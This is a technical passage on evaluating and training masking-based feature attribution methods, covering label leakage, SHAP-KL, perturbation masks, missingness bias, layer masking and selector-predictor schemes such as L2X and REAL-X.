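Carter and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reduced CIFAR-10 images to 5% of their pixels, chosen using the predicted class. None of their three networks became more accurate. ResNet20 stayed at 92.5%, and ResNet18 fell from 95.2% to 94.8%. But average confidence in the predicted class rose by 3.5 percentage points for ResNet20, 1.6 for ResNet18 and 1.2 for VGG16. Some increase isn't surprising, because their search keeps the pixels that best preserve this confidence, but the results show that a mask can make a network more confident without making it more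 accurate.

### Distribution-aware attribution

Jethani and colleagues propose scoring features by how well they preserve the probabilities of all the classes, instead of how much they support one. They call such methods distribution-aware. To compare the probabilities p(y) from the full input with the probabilities q(y) from a subset of features, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) · log[p(y)/q(y)]

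The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. In the hospital example, the full summary gives probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. A subset of words that gives 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of about 0.16, while one that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of 0.005. A distribution-aware method selects the second subset, even though the first gives readmission a higher probability.

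Their main example of such a method, SHAP-KL, gives each subset of features s the value

v(s) = −KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_s))

where x_s contains only the features in s. The score of a feature is its Shapley value, the average change in v when the feature joins a subset of the others. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so SHAP-KL samples several thousand and finds the scores whose sums best fit the sampled values.

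A class-dependent counterpart, SHAP-S, uses the probability of one chosen class as the value. Suppose adding "denies" to all the other words lowers the probability of readmission from 0.8 to 0.55. SHAP-S counts that step as −0.25, which pushes the word towards the bottom of the ranking for "readmitted", whereas SHAP-KL counts it as +0.16 because adding the word restores the full text's probabilities.

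Both methods need class probabilities for inputs with missing features, but an ordinary network isn't trained on such inputs. Jethani and colleagues therefore train a surrogate model, a second network that learns to predict the label from inputs with randomly chosen features missing. They also use a surrogate to evaluate explanations. Because its training masks are random and unrelated to the label, the surrogate can't learn to infer the label from the shape of a particular method's masks, as a network retrained on those masks could.

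To evaluate a method, they show the surrogate the top n% of each test input's features and record the average log-likelihood of the correct label. Plotting this against n gives an inclusion curve, and the area under the inclusion curve (iAUC) summarises it:

iAUC = average over n from 0 to 100 of E[log p_surr(y | top n% of x)]

Log-likelihoods are never positive, so scores closer to zero are better. In practice, the curve consists of 13 measured points joined by straight lines.

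A class-dependent method can inflate its iAUC if it uses the correct label. The best possible method that doesn't use the label is distribution-aware. For a given input, averaging the log-likelihood over its possible labels gives the negative KL divergence plus a term that doesn't depend on the explanation, so maximising iAUC means minimising the divergence averaged over n. SHAP-KL only approximates this, because it averages over all kinds of feature subsets instead of one growing list of top features.

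Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the best possible surrogate score never encodes, but that an explanation that encodes can still score higher than one that doesn't.

### Experiments on medical data

Jethani and colleagues compared seven class-dependent and three distribution-aware methods on three tasks:

| Data | Task | Network | Test inputs | Units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
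| Electrocardiograms (ECGs) | Detect a conduction fault in the heart | ResNet | 2,163 | 0.08-second segments |
| Photographs of the retina | Grade diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 | DenseNet121 | 2,500 | Blocks of 32 × 32 pixels |
| Hospital discharge summaries | Predict readmission within 30 days | BERT | 584 | Word fragments |

The class-dependent methods first received the correct labels. On all three tasks, many of them achieved a higher log-likelihood with a subset of the features than the surrogate did with the full input. SHAP-KL and a faster version, FastSHAP-KL, generally didn't.

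Such an excess could also arise without leakage, because the surrogate may estimate probabilities better from fewer features. The distribution-aware methods give some idea of how large this effect is. FastSHAP-KL on the retinal photographs and SHAP-KL on the discharge summaries also rose slightly above the full input, and neither method can leak the label because neither uses it. Their excess was smaller than that of the class-dependent methods, so Jethani and colleagues conclude that leakage caused most of the difference. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since different methods select different subsets of features and the surrogate's errors may vary from subset to subset.

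The evidence from the retinal photographs is the weakest. Puli and colleagues, who include one of the earlier paper's authors, cite this experiment as a case in which errors in the estimated probabilities made subsets score higher than the full input. The test set may have contributed to these errors because it contained equal numbers of all five grades, whereas 73.5% of the full collection showed healthy eyes. A surrogate trained mostly on healthy eyes would tend to give severe disease too low a probability on a balanced test set.

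In the second experiment, the class-dependent methods had to use the predicted class. These are the resulting iAUC scores:

| Method | ECGs | Retinal photographs | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Distribution-aware* | | | |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | – |
| *Class-dependent* | | | |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
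| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

Distribution-aware methods had the best score on the ECGs and the retinal photographs, but the results don't clearly favour either group. Grad-CAM almost matched the best method on the ECGs, and LIME and SHAP-S were slightly ahead on the discharge summaries. On the retinal photographs, giving all five grades equal probability would score −1.61, and five of the ten methods did worse. Jethani and colleagues recommend distribution-aware methods over class-dependent ones that use the correct label, but make no general recommendation between distribution-aware methods and those that use the predicted class.

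They also tested SHAP-KL and SHAP-S on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which Lee and Chang report their highest accuracy. With the correct label, SHAP-S did better on part of each image than the surrogate did on the whole image, which SHAP-KL never did. When SHAP-S had to use the predicted class, its iAUC was −1.461, compared with −1.008 for SHAP-KL. So on these photographs too, a class-dependent method can produce the pattern expected from leakage. But the experiment used hard masks and a surrogate, so we can't tell from it how much of Lee and Chang's gain came from the label.

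### What masked input accuracy can still compare

The best defence of masked input accuracy is that it uses the label deliberately. Lee and Chang interpret the label as, in effect, a signal that the attribution method sends back to the pixels. The network's output on the masked image then shows whether the signal arrived. Every method uses the same labels, images and network, so any difference in accuracy must come from the methods.

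This makes the score a useful test of whether an attribution depends on the class. Guided Backpropagation scores badly, as it should, because its maps barely change with the class. Lee and Chang also point out that a person has to judge whether a method passes the tests with random weights, whereas their test produces a number.

But a method can transmit the label without finding anything relevant in the image. For example, a rule could leave one horizontal strip of each photograph visible, at a height that depends on the label. A newly trained student could then learn to predict the class from the strip's position, whatever the strip contained.

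Unmasked accuracy is also a poor baseline for judging how much label information was lost. Masking removes information from the photograph and adds information about the label, and accuracy reflects both effects. On CIFAR-100, the first round with Gradient × Sign-of-Input lowered accuracy and the second raised it above the starting value, although the mask transmitted the label in the same way both times. The score can therefore rank methods on the same network after the same number of rounds, but it doesn't measure how much irrelevant material they remove.

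Class-dependent attributions can also be used without leaking the label. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing. A chemist could compute attributions for the "stops growth" class on every molecule to see which parts favour it. Because the class is the same each time, it can't reveal a molecule's label.

### Controls that could separate the explanations

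Lee and Chang describe only masks made for the correct label. Repeating their procedure with other labels would help show where the gain comes from.

Masks computed from the predicted class can be made for unlabelled photographs, so an accuracy clearly above 91.5% would be a real improvement. The experiment needs new masks only for the roughly 850 misclassified images, because the masks for the others would stay the same. If accuracy didn't improve, masking would be no use for classifying new images. The masks might still filter well, because a mask that correctly keeps the evidence for a wrong prediction also preserves the error.

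Computing the mask from a deliberately wrong label tests more directly how strongly the mask pushes the network. Suppose the network correctly recognises a photograph of a frog, and we make the mask for "truck". If the network classifies nearly all such images as trucks, the high accuracy with correct labels depends little on the objects in the photographs. If it classifies few of them as trucks, the mask must depend on evidence already in the image. The difference between the success rates for correct and wrong labels would roughly measure how much the photograph contributes. We have some reason to expect a strong push, since each round in effect adds the gradient of the target class to a faded copy of the image.

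Random labels would give the clearest test of whether the student networks learn the class from the masks themselves. We could assign every training and test image a random class, make its mask for that class, and train a student to predict the class from the masked image. The original photographs contain no information about these labels, so any accuracy reliably above 10% would have to come from the masks. If the students still scored close to 100%, their success in the original experiment would not be evidence that the masks had removed clutter.

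For the original network, making a mask for each of the ten classes for every CIFAR-10 test image would cover the predicted, wrong and random labels in 100,000 runs of the procedure. Recording the results after each round would also be useful, because the balance between filtering and pushing may change as the image fades.

The experiments by Carter and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues come close to the control with predicted labels, but both used hard masks. Carter and colleagues also used a different selection method, and their networks didn't gain accuracy. For the score that Lee and Chang use, Shah and colleagues report only the difference in accuracy between networks trained on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels, so it's unclear whether masking gave higher accuracy than the full images. They report separate accuracies for rankings based on the absolute gradient, and these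 accuracies fell as they hid more pixels.

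## Masks optimised for one input, and what replaces hidden features

An attribution mask comes from a formula, and the network's response to it is only known afterwards. The alternative is to decide what response the mask should produce and search for a mask that produces it. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, describe two versions of this search. Preservation looks for the smallest part of an image that keeps the class score high:

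minimise λ·Σ_i m_i − f_c(Φ(x; m))

Deletion looks for the smallest part whose removal makes the score collapse:

minimise λ·Σ_i (1 − m_i) + f_c(Φ(x; m))

Here Φ(x; m) is the masked image. A mask value of 1 keeps a pixel, and λ is the penalty for each pixel kept or deleted.

The linear classifier from the previous sections shows the effect of λ. For the input (1, 1, 1.5), the score B = y + 2z gets nothing from x, 1 from y and 3 from z. If hiding a feature sets it to zero, preservation keeps y only when λ is below 1, and z only when λ is below 3. A λ of 0.5 keeps y and z, a λ of 2 keeps only z, and a λ of 4 keeps nothing. The search drops x for any positive λ, although x was the main evidence for the rival class.

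For a deep network, Fong and Vedaldi find the mask with 300 small steps of gradient descent. If hidden pixels are set to zero and the search starts from the full image, the first step follows Gradient × Input. Later steps recalculate the gradient on the partly masked image. Unlike Lee and Chang's repeated multiplication, this search can restore a pixel it removed earlier.

Anyone can check the resulting masks by editing the photograph. In one picture of chocolate sauce, the deletion mask covered a spoon, and blurring the spoon lowered the "chocolate sauce" score more than blurring the jar. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training photographs for this class contain more spoons than jars. In another picture, a different method had highlighted the back bumper of a truck, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

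### When a mask works like an attack

A mask with one free value per pixel can change the network's score without hiding anything important. Fong and Vedaldi show one deletion mask that drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and another that added sharp marks to the sky but left the pole it should have deleted. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) show a mask that changed a photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the network no longer recognised the tabby cat in it. These masks behave like adversarial examples, and their effect comes entirely from the pattern they add.

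The usual remedy is a penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values, called total variation:

TV(m) = Σ_ij (m_ij − m_i,j+1)² + Σ_ij (m_ij − m_i+1,j)²

A 4 × 4 mask that keeps half its pixels has a penalty of 4 if the visible pixels form a solid block on one side, because four neighbouring pairs differ. The penalty rises to 24 if the pixels form a chessboard, because all 24 neighbouring pairs differ.

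The penalty is much weaker against faint patterns. A chessboard that alternates between 1 and 0.98 over a 224 × 224 image adds only about 40 to the penalty, whereas the outline of a single 100 × 100 square adds 400. Fong and Vedaldi therefore also optimise a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values and enlarge it, which rules out pixel-sized patterns. They also shift the image by a few pixels at random during optimisation, so that the mask can't depend on exact alignment.

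To test the result, they blurred the finished masks further, turned them into hard masks and applied them to 5,000 photographs. Class probabilities fell quickly whether they filled the hidden regions with blur, noise or a constant colour. This is good evidence that the masks didn't depend on fine patterns or on one kind of fill, but the outline of the hidden regions could still have had an effect, since it was the same for all three fills.

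### Fixing the area

Even with these precautions, someone has to choose how to weigh the score against the mask's size and smoothness, and different choices give different masks. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the area instead. For each area a, they look for the smooth mask that gives the highest class score:

m_a = argmax f_c(Φ(x; m)), over smooth masks that keep a fraction a of the image

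They then report the smallest area whose best mask reaches a chosen score, usually that of the full image.

The method enforces the area by sorting the mask values and comparing them with a list that has the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. For four pixels and an area of one half, the target is (0, 0, 1, 1). A mask of (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 1) becomes (0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1) after sorting, and the penalty, which is the sum of the squared differences, is 0.06. A mask with 0.5 everywhere has the right average but a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore pushes the mask values towards zero and one as well as pushing the mask towards the right size.

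Fong and colleagues searched for the 15% of a porcupine photograph that gave the correct class the highest score, and this region scored higher than the whole image. The search can do this by hiding evidence against the class. As with Lee and Chang's masks, a high score doesn't show that the network originally relied on this region alone.

Fong and colleagues argue that one such mask describes a whole family, because no smaller mask reaches the same score. No smaller mask does so only among the smooth masks they consider, and only if gradient descent found the best mask at each size. They also report that in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the mask grew towards the reported area. But they tested only six areas, the smallest being 5% and 10%. If a mask of either size already matched the full image's score, there were no two smaller areas to compare, so the image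 passed automatically.

### Predicting a mask in one pass

Searching takes hundreds of steps per image, or 1,600 in the fixed-area version. Dabkowski and Gal instead train a second network to predict the mask directly. They want a mask that does well at both preservation and deletion, because either can mislead when used alone. In a photograph of several seals, the smallest sufficient region was part of one seal's face, while the smallest region whose removal prevented recognition was much larger. Their training objective combines the two:

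L(m) = λ₁·TV(m) + λ₂·mean(m) − log f_c(kept part) + λ₃·f_c(removed part)^λ₄

The first two terms keep the mask smooth and small. The third rewards a high probability for class c when the network receives only the kept part of the input, and the last penalises any probability the network still assigns to c when it receives only the rest.

The mask predictor receives an image and the class to explain. When Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the correct class, the predictor ignored the class and masked the dominant object. They therefore supplied a wrong class 30% of the time and trained the predictor to return an empty mask for it. They also chose at random whether to replace the hidden parts of the image with a strong blur or with a random colour and noise, so that the predictor couldn't adapt to one kind of replacement.

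The predictor handles more than a hundred images a second. A common test compares a box around the highlighted region with a box drawn by a person, and counts an error if the two overlap too little. With GoogLeNet as the classifier, the predictor's error rate was 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's search and 46.3% for a box placed in the centre of every image. The predictor was given the correct class in this test. Finding the object also doesn't prove that the classifier used it. Dabkowski and Gal accept that the predictor could still learn to produce adversarial masks, but they consider this difficult in practice because the predictor is more likely to produce some patterns than others.

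Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested which parts of these methods matter. Their mask predictor has only two convolutional layers. Its input includes the classifier's internal activations but not the correct class, so under Jethani and colleagues' second lemma it cannot leak the label on average. For the removed part, they found that making the classifier as uncertain as possible worked better than lowering the score of one class.

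With a fixed ResNet-50 classifier, the localisation error was 48.2% when the predictor used only the earliest of five groups of layers and 36.1% when it used only the last two. Most of the information needed to find the object was therefore already in the classifier's late layers. This may explain why a predictor trained on only ten images per class had an error of 38.5%, close to the 35.8% after full training.

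Those last two figures come from a version that also keeps training the classifier on masked images. It locates objects better, but Phang and colleagues point out that it searches for regions any classifier could use, so it may explain a particular classifier poorly. The classifier can also learn to recognise a class from what the mask has removed, which becomes a central problem when a selector and a predictor train together.

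Mask learning has since spread from pixels to networks' internal components. Zhang and colleagues group methods that search for masks over input features with those that learn masks over a network's components to isolate a working subnetwork. *Matryoshka attribution*, described earlier, also learns masks inside a network, while the 2025 method that searches for alternative regions still masks pixels.

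### Replacing activations with noise

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, place the mask inside the network and measure what passes through it in bits. At a chosen layer, they mix each activation R with random noise ε:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

The noise has the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as that activation has across many images. If λ is 1, the activation passes unchanged, and if λ is 0, only noise remains. They then search for the values of λ that minimise

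classification loss + β × information passed

where β sets the price of a bit. The information term is the KL divergence between the distribution of Z for this image and the distribution of pure noise. For one activation, with r = (R − μ)/σ, it works out as

−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1]

in natural units, which we divide by ln 2 to get bits. With λ at one half, an activation two standard deviations from its mean costs about 1.2 bits, while an average activation costs about 0.5. Adding the costs over all channels at a position gives the heatmap. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces passed up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree almost none.

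The search starts with λ close to 1 and takes ten steps, each with ten samples of noise. A second version trains a small network to predict λ in one pass, but Schulz and colleagues recommend the search because it performs better. On ResNet-50, 62% of the search's highest-scoring pixels fell inside the box around the object, compared with 47% for Guided Grad-CAM, the best earlier method in their test.

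The information term provably never underestimates the information passed, so the network doesn't need a region assigned zero bits to make the prediction. The network may still have used that region when no noise was added. In a photograph of two mallards, for example, the search could replace one bird's features with noise because the other bird is enough for the prediction.

The guarantee has two further limits. The mask acts on activations that already combine information from neighbouring pixels, so a zero applies to a position in the layer and not strictly to the pixels beneath it. The guarantee also covers only the values in a silenced region, and whether that region is silenced depends on the rest of the image and on the target class. After the search, the network usually gave the target class a probability close to 1, which Schulz and colleagues interpret as a sign that the noise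 had removed only evidence against that class.

### What does it mean to remove a pixel?

Every method so far needs something to put in place of hidden features. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three definitions of a missing feature, and a small example shows how much they can differ. Suppose two pixels always have the same value, 0 or 1 equally often, and a network multiplies them. Both are 1 in our image, so the output is 1. We now hide the second pixel:

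- If we replace it with a fixed baseline of 0, the output is 0.
- If we take its value from random other images and average the results, the output is 0.5.
- If we infer its value from the visible pixel, the output is 1.

The first two definitions run the network on the input (1, 0), which never occurs in the data. The third avoids this, and Covert and colleagues argue that it is the only one consistent with the standard rules of probability. But it makes the second pixel look unnecessary, although the network's calculation uses both pixels.

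Practical fills for photographs have the same trade-off. Fills that remove the old content thoroughly tend to produce unfamiliar images, and fills that look natural tend to preserve or restore the content they were meant to hide.

| Replacement | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Black or grey | Adds a flat shape with a sharp outline |
| Blur | Leaves large, smooth areas such as a seashore almost unchanged |
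| Noise | Adds a texture and sharp contrasts |
| Inpainting by a generative model | Can restore the hidden object |
| Reserved mask token | Is unfamiliar unless the network met it in training |
| Dropping tokens | Works for transformers, but the gaps still have positions |

A plain colour can also be evidence. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green fill, which could suggest grass and so raise the score for "giraffe". Inpainting can instead restore the hidden feature. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) point out in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* that if a mask hides a dog's snout, the most likely completion is another snout. When Phang and colleagues tried two inpainting networks with their fixed classifier, the localisation error rose from 36.1% to more than 39%, while a blurred fill barely changed it.

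Language models such as BERT have a reserved token for a hidden word. Replacing a word with this token avoids introducing a misleading one, but a classifier has to see the token often during training to learn what it means. Jethani and colleagues likewise train their surrogate models on inputs with randomly missing features.

### Black patches that look like crosswords

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much hiding parts of an image with black, a common fill, disturbs a network. They divided ImageNet photographs into 16 × 16 pixel squares and blacked out more and more of them. With half the squares gone, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important squares were removed first. Once a quarter of the image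 was black, the new predictions mostly had little to do with the original ones. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

The bias also affects explanations that rely on hiding features. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the regions LIME ranked as most important overlapped between colours little more than randomly chosen regions would. When they tested the explanations by blacking out the top regions, random explanations changed the prediction about as fast as LIME's, because the black fill disrupted the prediction so much that the choice of region barely mattered.

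Training on images with half the squares blacked out greatly reduced the problem, and the network's own explanations then did better than the random ones. But retraining produces a different network, so it can't directly show what the original network used.

### Masking every layer of a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi try to avoid the bias without retraining. A convolutional filter needs a value at every position, so they can't simply cut a hole in the image. Their method, layer masking, carries the mask through the network alongside the image:

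1. Before each convolution or pooling step, it fills a narrow band inside the hidden region with averages of the nearest visible values. This prevents a sharp edge from setting off the filters.
2. After the step, an output position counts as visible if its filter covered at least one visible position. The next layer ignores the other positions.
3. Near the end, where the network averages its features over the whole image, the method averages only over visible positions.

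The table shows ResNet-50's average accuracy as the share of 16 × 16 squares that are hidden rises from none to all, measured as the area under the accuracy curve. The second network's training images included grey patches.

| Network and fill | Random squares first | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Standard, grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
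| Standard, layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |
| Trained with grey patches, black | 0.651 | 0.612 | 0.799 |
| Trained with grey patches, grey | 0.723 | 0.624 | 0.807 |
| Trained with grey patches, layer masking | 0.605 | 0.540 | 0.749 |

For the standard network with black or grey squares, hiding random squares did more harm than hiding the most important ones first. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered squares look like a maze, whereas important squares tend to lie together. With layer masking, hiding the most important squares first did more harm, as we would expect if accuracy now depends more on what the mask hides than on its pattern. Without its padding, layer masking was only slightly better than a grey fill on average over several kinds of region. The network that had trained with grey patches did best with a grey fill.

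### Reading a hidden object from its outline

High accuracy after masking can also be a bad sign. If a mask follows the edge of a pair of sunglasses exactly, filling it with black leaves a shape that still looks very much like sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this on photographs that the network had classified correctly. They masked the object along its outline. As a control, they cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which hid the same area but left no recognisable outline.

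ResNet-50 still named hidden objects more often when they were covered with a black or grey fill than when layer masking was used. The effect was strong for sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive shapes and are often close in colour to the fill. For some classes, such as T-shirts, accuracy could be higher with the object hidden than with the rearranged mask. From this accuracy alone, a researcher might conclude that the network recognises such objects from their background.

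Balasubramanian and Feizi measure reliance on the outline by the accuracy gap between the two conditions, and they interpret a larger gap as less reliance. But the gap also depends on how much a method disturbs the network, because the rearranged mask usually uncovers part of the object, and a less disturbed network will recognise more of that part. Layer masking had the highest accuracy in that condition, which widened its gap for a reason unrelated to outlines. Its low accuracy with the object hidden is better evidence, although even that can't separate the object's shape from its colour.

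The fill can also mislead in the other direction. With a black fill, the network often mistook a hidden prairie grouse for a black grouse, and a hidden bee-eater for a kite or a vulture. Training with grey patches raised accuracy overall, but the network still used the outlines of hidden sunglasses and megaliths. Training on a fill therefore doesn't necessarily stop a network from using the mask's shape.

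### Dropping patches from a transformer

A vision transformer can drop hidden patches instead of filling them in, because it processes an image as a set of patch tokens and can run with some of them missing. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of hidden squares from a small vision transformer, ViT-S. Its predictions stayed spread across the classes, and its original prediction often survived the removal of large parts of the image. When the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. LIME's explanations no longer depended on a fill colour, and the network's own explanations clearly beat random ones without any retraining. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) relies on the same property. It shows masked photographs that transformers classify correctly after dropping tokens, while ResNet-50 misclassifies them as other plausible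 classes.

These comparisons change both the network and the removal method. Some of the advantage comes from the network. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite earlier work in which transformers kept up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the image blacked out, and in their own tests, transformers were more robust than ResNets that used layer masking.

Dropping tokens makes a transformer insensitive to the mask's fill colour, but Balasubramanian and Feizi overstate the effect when they say it makes the transformer completely insensitive to the mask's shape. Each remaining token carries its position in the image, so together they still show the outline of the gap. A transformer trained only on whole photographs has had no reason to learn what such gaps mean, but one trained on masked photographs could learn to predict the class from them.

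## Training a feature selector together with a predictor

Many methods train the classifier on masked images, so that it learns to handle blank regions, and train the network that makes the masks at the same time. Phang and colleagues pointed out the risk that the classifier recognises a class from what the mask has removed. This can even be the best solution under the usual training objective.

The selector receives the full input x and produces a hard mask s. The predictor receives only the masked input m(x, s) and estimates the probability of each class y. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

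E[log q_pred(y | m(x, s)) − λ·R(s)], with s ~ q_sel(s | x)

R(s) increases with the number of visible features, and λ controls how heavily each one is penalized. After training, the selector can identify the relevant features of a new input in one pass.

### Training through a yes-or-no choice

The selector either shows or hides each feature, so a small change in its weights usually leaves the mask unchanged. The predictor's gradient therefore gives no direction for improving the selector.

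Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, replace the choice with a smooth approximation during training. Their method, L2X, shows at most k features:

1. The selector gives each feature i a probability p_i.
2. L2X adds random noise to each log p_i. The noise is G_i = −log(−log u_i), where u_i is a random number between 0 and 1. Picking the feature with the largest total would be the same as drawing one feature with these probabilities.
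3. Instead of picking one, L2X divides the totals by a temperature of 0.1 and applies a softmax.
4. It repeats the draw k times, takes each feature's largest value, and multiplies the input by the result.

For two features with totals of 1.0 and 0.7, an ordinary softmax gives weights of 0.57 and 0.43. The low temperature changes these to 0.95 and 0.05, which is close to a hard mask but still has a gradient. After training, L2X drops the noise and selects the k features with the highest weights. Chen and colleagues designed the method to explain an existing model, so the predictor learns to reproduce that model's outputs rather than the true labels.

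*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and Schaar) keeps the hard mask and trains the selector by trial and error. The selector gives each feature a probability of being visible and samples the mask independently for each feature, so the number of visible features can vary between inputs. Training makes masks that give good results more likely. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) describes this in reinforcement learning terms, with the selector as the actor and the predictor as the critic.

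A third network, the baseline, classifies the full input. Suppose it gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and each visible feature adds a penalty of 0.05. A mask that shows two features and leads the predictor to a probability of 0.8 scores log 0.8 − log 0.9 − 0.10, or about −0.22. A mask that shows one feature and leads to a probability of 0.5 scores about −0.64, so training favours the first mask. Subtracting the baseline's result mainly serves to reduce variance, as Covert and colleagues explain, and doesn't change which mask is better. Some images are hard to classify under any mask, and the subtraction keeps that difficulty from obscuring the differences between masks.

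### How one pixel can carry the answer

The joint objective does not require the visible features to be evidence for the class. In the bird photograph example, the selector could classify each picture itself, then show only the top left pixel for a waterbird and only the top right pixel for a landbird. The predictor would only need to learn which corner goes with which class.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that the joint training objective favours masks that encode the label. If the input determines the label with certainty and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution shows at most one feature per input. The proof assigns a different feature to each class. The selector identifies the class and shows the matching feature, and the predictor learns which class each feature stands for. This predicts the label as well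 as the full input could, and masks that show more features incur a higher penalty.

The argument also applies to uncertain labels, because a mask can encode a set of class probabilities. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and there are 307,721 ways to show two or fewer of them. That is enough to encode finely graded probabilities without using any pixel values.

This effect appeared when Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to show the predictor one pixel of each MNIST digit. The predictor classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network given the whole image. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits that well, so most of the information must come from the pixel's position.

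The selector processes only the image, so it encodes its own prediction rather than leaking the true label. The accuracy is therefore real, even though the visible pixel isn't the evidence for the prediction.

Chen and colleagues' tests are less open to this objection. They gave the selected features to the original model, which had never trained with the selector and so couldn't have learned a code from it. With ten words from each film review, the model made the same prediction as on the full review more than 90% of the time. For pictures of the digits 3 and 8, four of the 49 patches were enough to get the same prediction in 95.8% of cases. These tests show that L2X can find useful features when it has to select several, but not that joint training makes it do so. The hidden parts were also set to zero, which might have skewed the original models' predictions in either direction.

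### Features that decide which other features matter

Joint training can also leave out a feature that every prediction depends on. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, in patients with chest pain. If the troponin level is abnormal, heart imaging may be the best guide to the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. They call troponin a control flow feature because it determines which of the other results matters.

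A selector can use the troponin level without showing it to the predictor. It shows the heart imaging when the level is abnormal and the X-ray when it is normal, and the predictor uses whichever result it receives to infer the branch. Showing troponin as well would add to the penalty without improving the prediction. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution always omits such features if each branch uses a different set of other features.

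Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, show that the problem is wider. Suppose ice cream sells only on days of at least 25°C, so the temperature determines the outcome. The selector can show the predictor the temperature on cold days and replace it with zero on warm ones. The predictor learns that zero means warm weather and makes no mistakes, but the explanation omits the only relevant feature on every warm day. Ellinson and colleagues derive a lower bound on how often the best solution misidentifies features in such cases, and report that error rates in their experiments were often close to it.

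### An evaluator trained on random masks

Detecting a code requires giving the masked input to a predictor that hasn't learned the code. Jethani and colleagues therefore train an evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden. Because the masks are random, they contain no code for EVAL-X to learn, as with the surrogate models in *Don't be fooled*. A perfectly trained evaluator would output the true class probabilities given any set of visible features.

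Their remedy, REAL-X, applies this idea during training. The predictor learns only from random masks, so it never adapts to the selector's choices. The selector learns to find a small set of features that this predictor can use. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues also class REAL-X as class-independent, since its masks depend on the input alone.

To check that any improvement comes from separate training, they built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation method as REAL-X but trains the two networks jointly. These are the results on MNIST:

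| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to chance for ten digits. BASE-X selected few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7, and INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit. REAL-X selected pixels along the digit or in places that distinguish one digit from another.

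The table is strong evidence that the joint methods encode, but it exaggerates the contrast. For each method, Jethani and colleagues used the setting with the fewest features that stayed within 5% of the full network's accuracy. This rule selects the cases where a code works best, and it compares L2X's single pixel with much larger selections. EVAL-X was also trained on images in which each of the 784 pixels was hidden with a probability of one half. This leaves about 392 pixels visible, and nearly always between 350 and 434, so practically none of its training images would have had only one visible pixel. REAL-X has a further advantage because its selector was trained against a predictor made in the same way as EVAL-X. Its accuracy still fell by 7 points with EVAL-X, which suggests that the selector had partly fitted the quirks of its own predictor.

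The synthetic tests avoid some of these problems because the relevant features are known. Each input has 11 random numbers, and the sign of the last one decides which formula produces the label. In the first of three datasets, one formula uses two of the other features and the second uses four:

| Method | Control feature selected | Relevant features found | Share of selection that was irrelevant | Own accuracy | EVAL-X accuracy |
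|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3% | 78.5% | 22.0% | 67.1% | 68.4% |
| INVASE | 41.1% | 80.6% | 1.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% |
| BASE-X | 35.0% | 84.7% | 1.3% | 71.0% | 68.5% |
| REAL-X | 100.0% | 98.4% | 10.7% | 70.1% | 68.6% |

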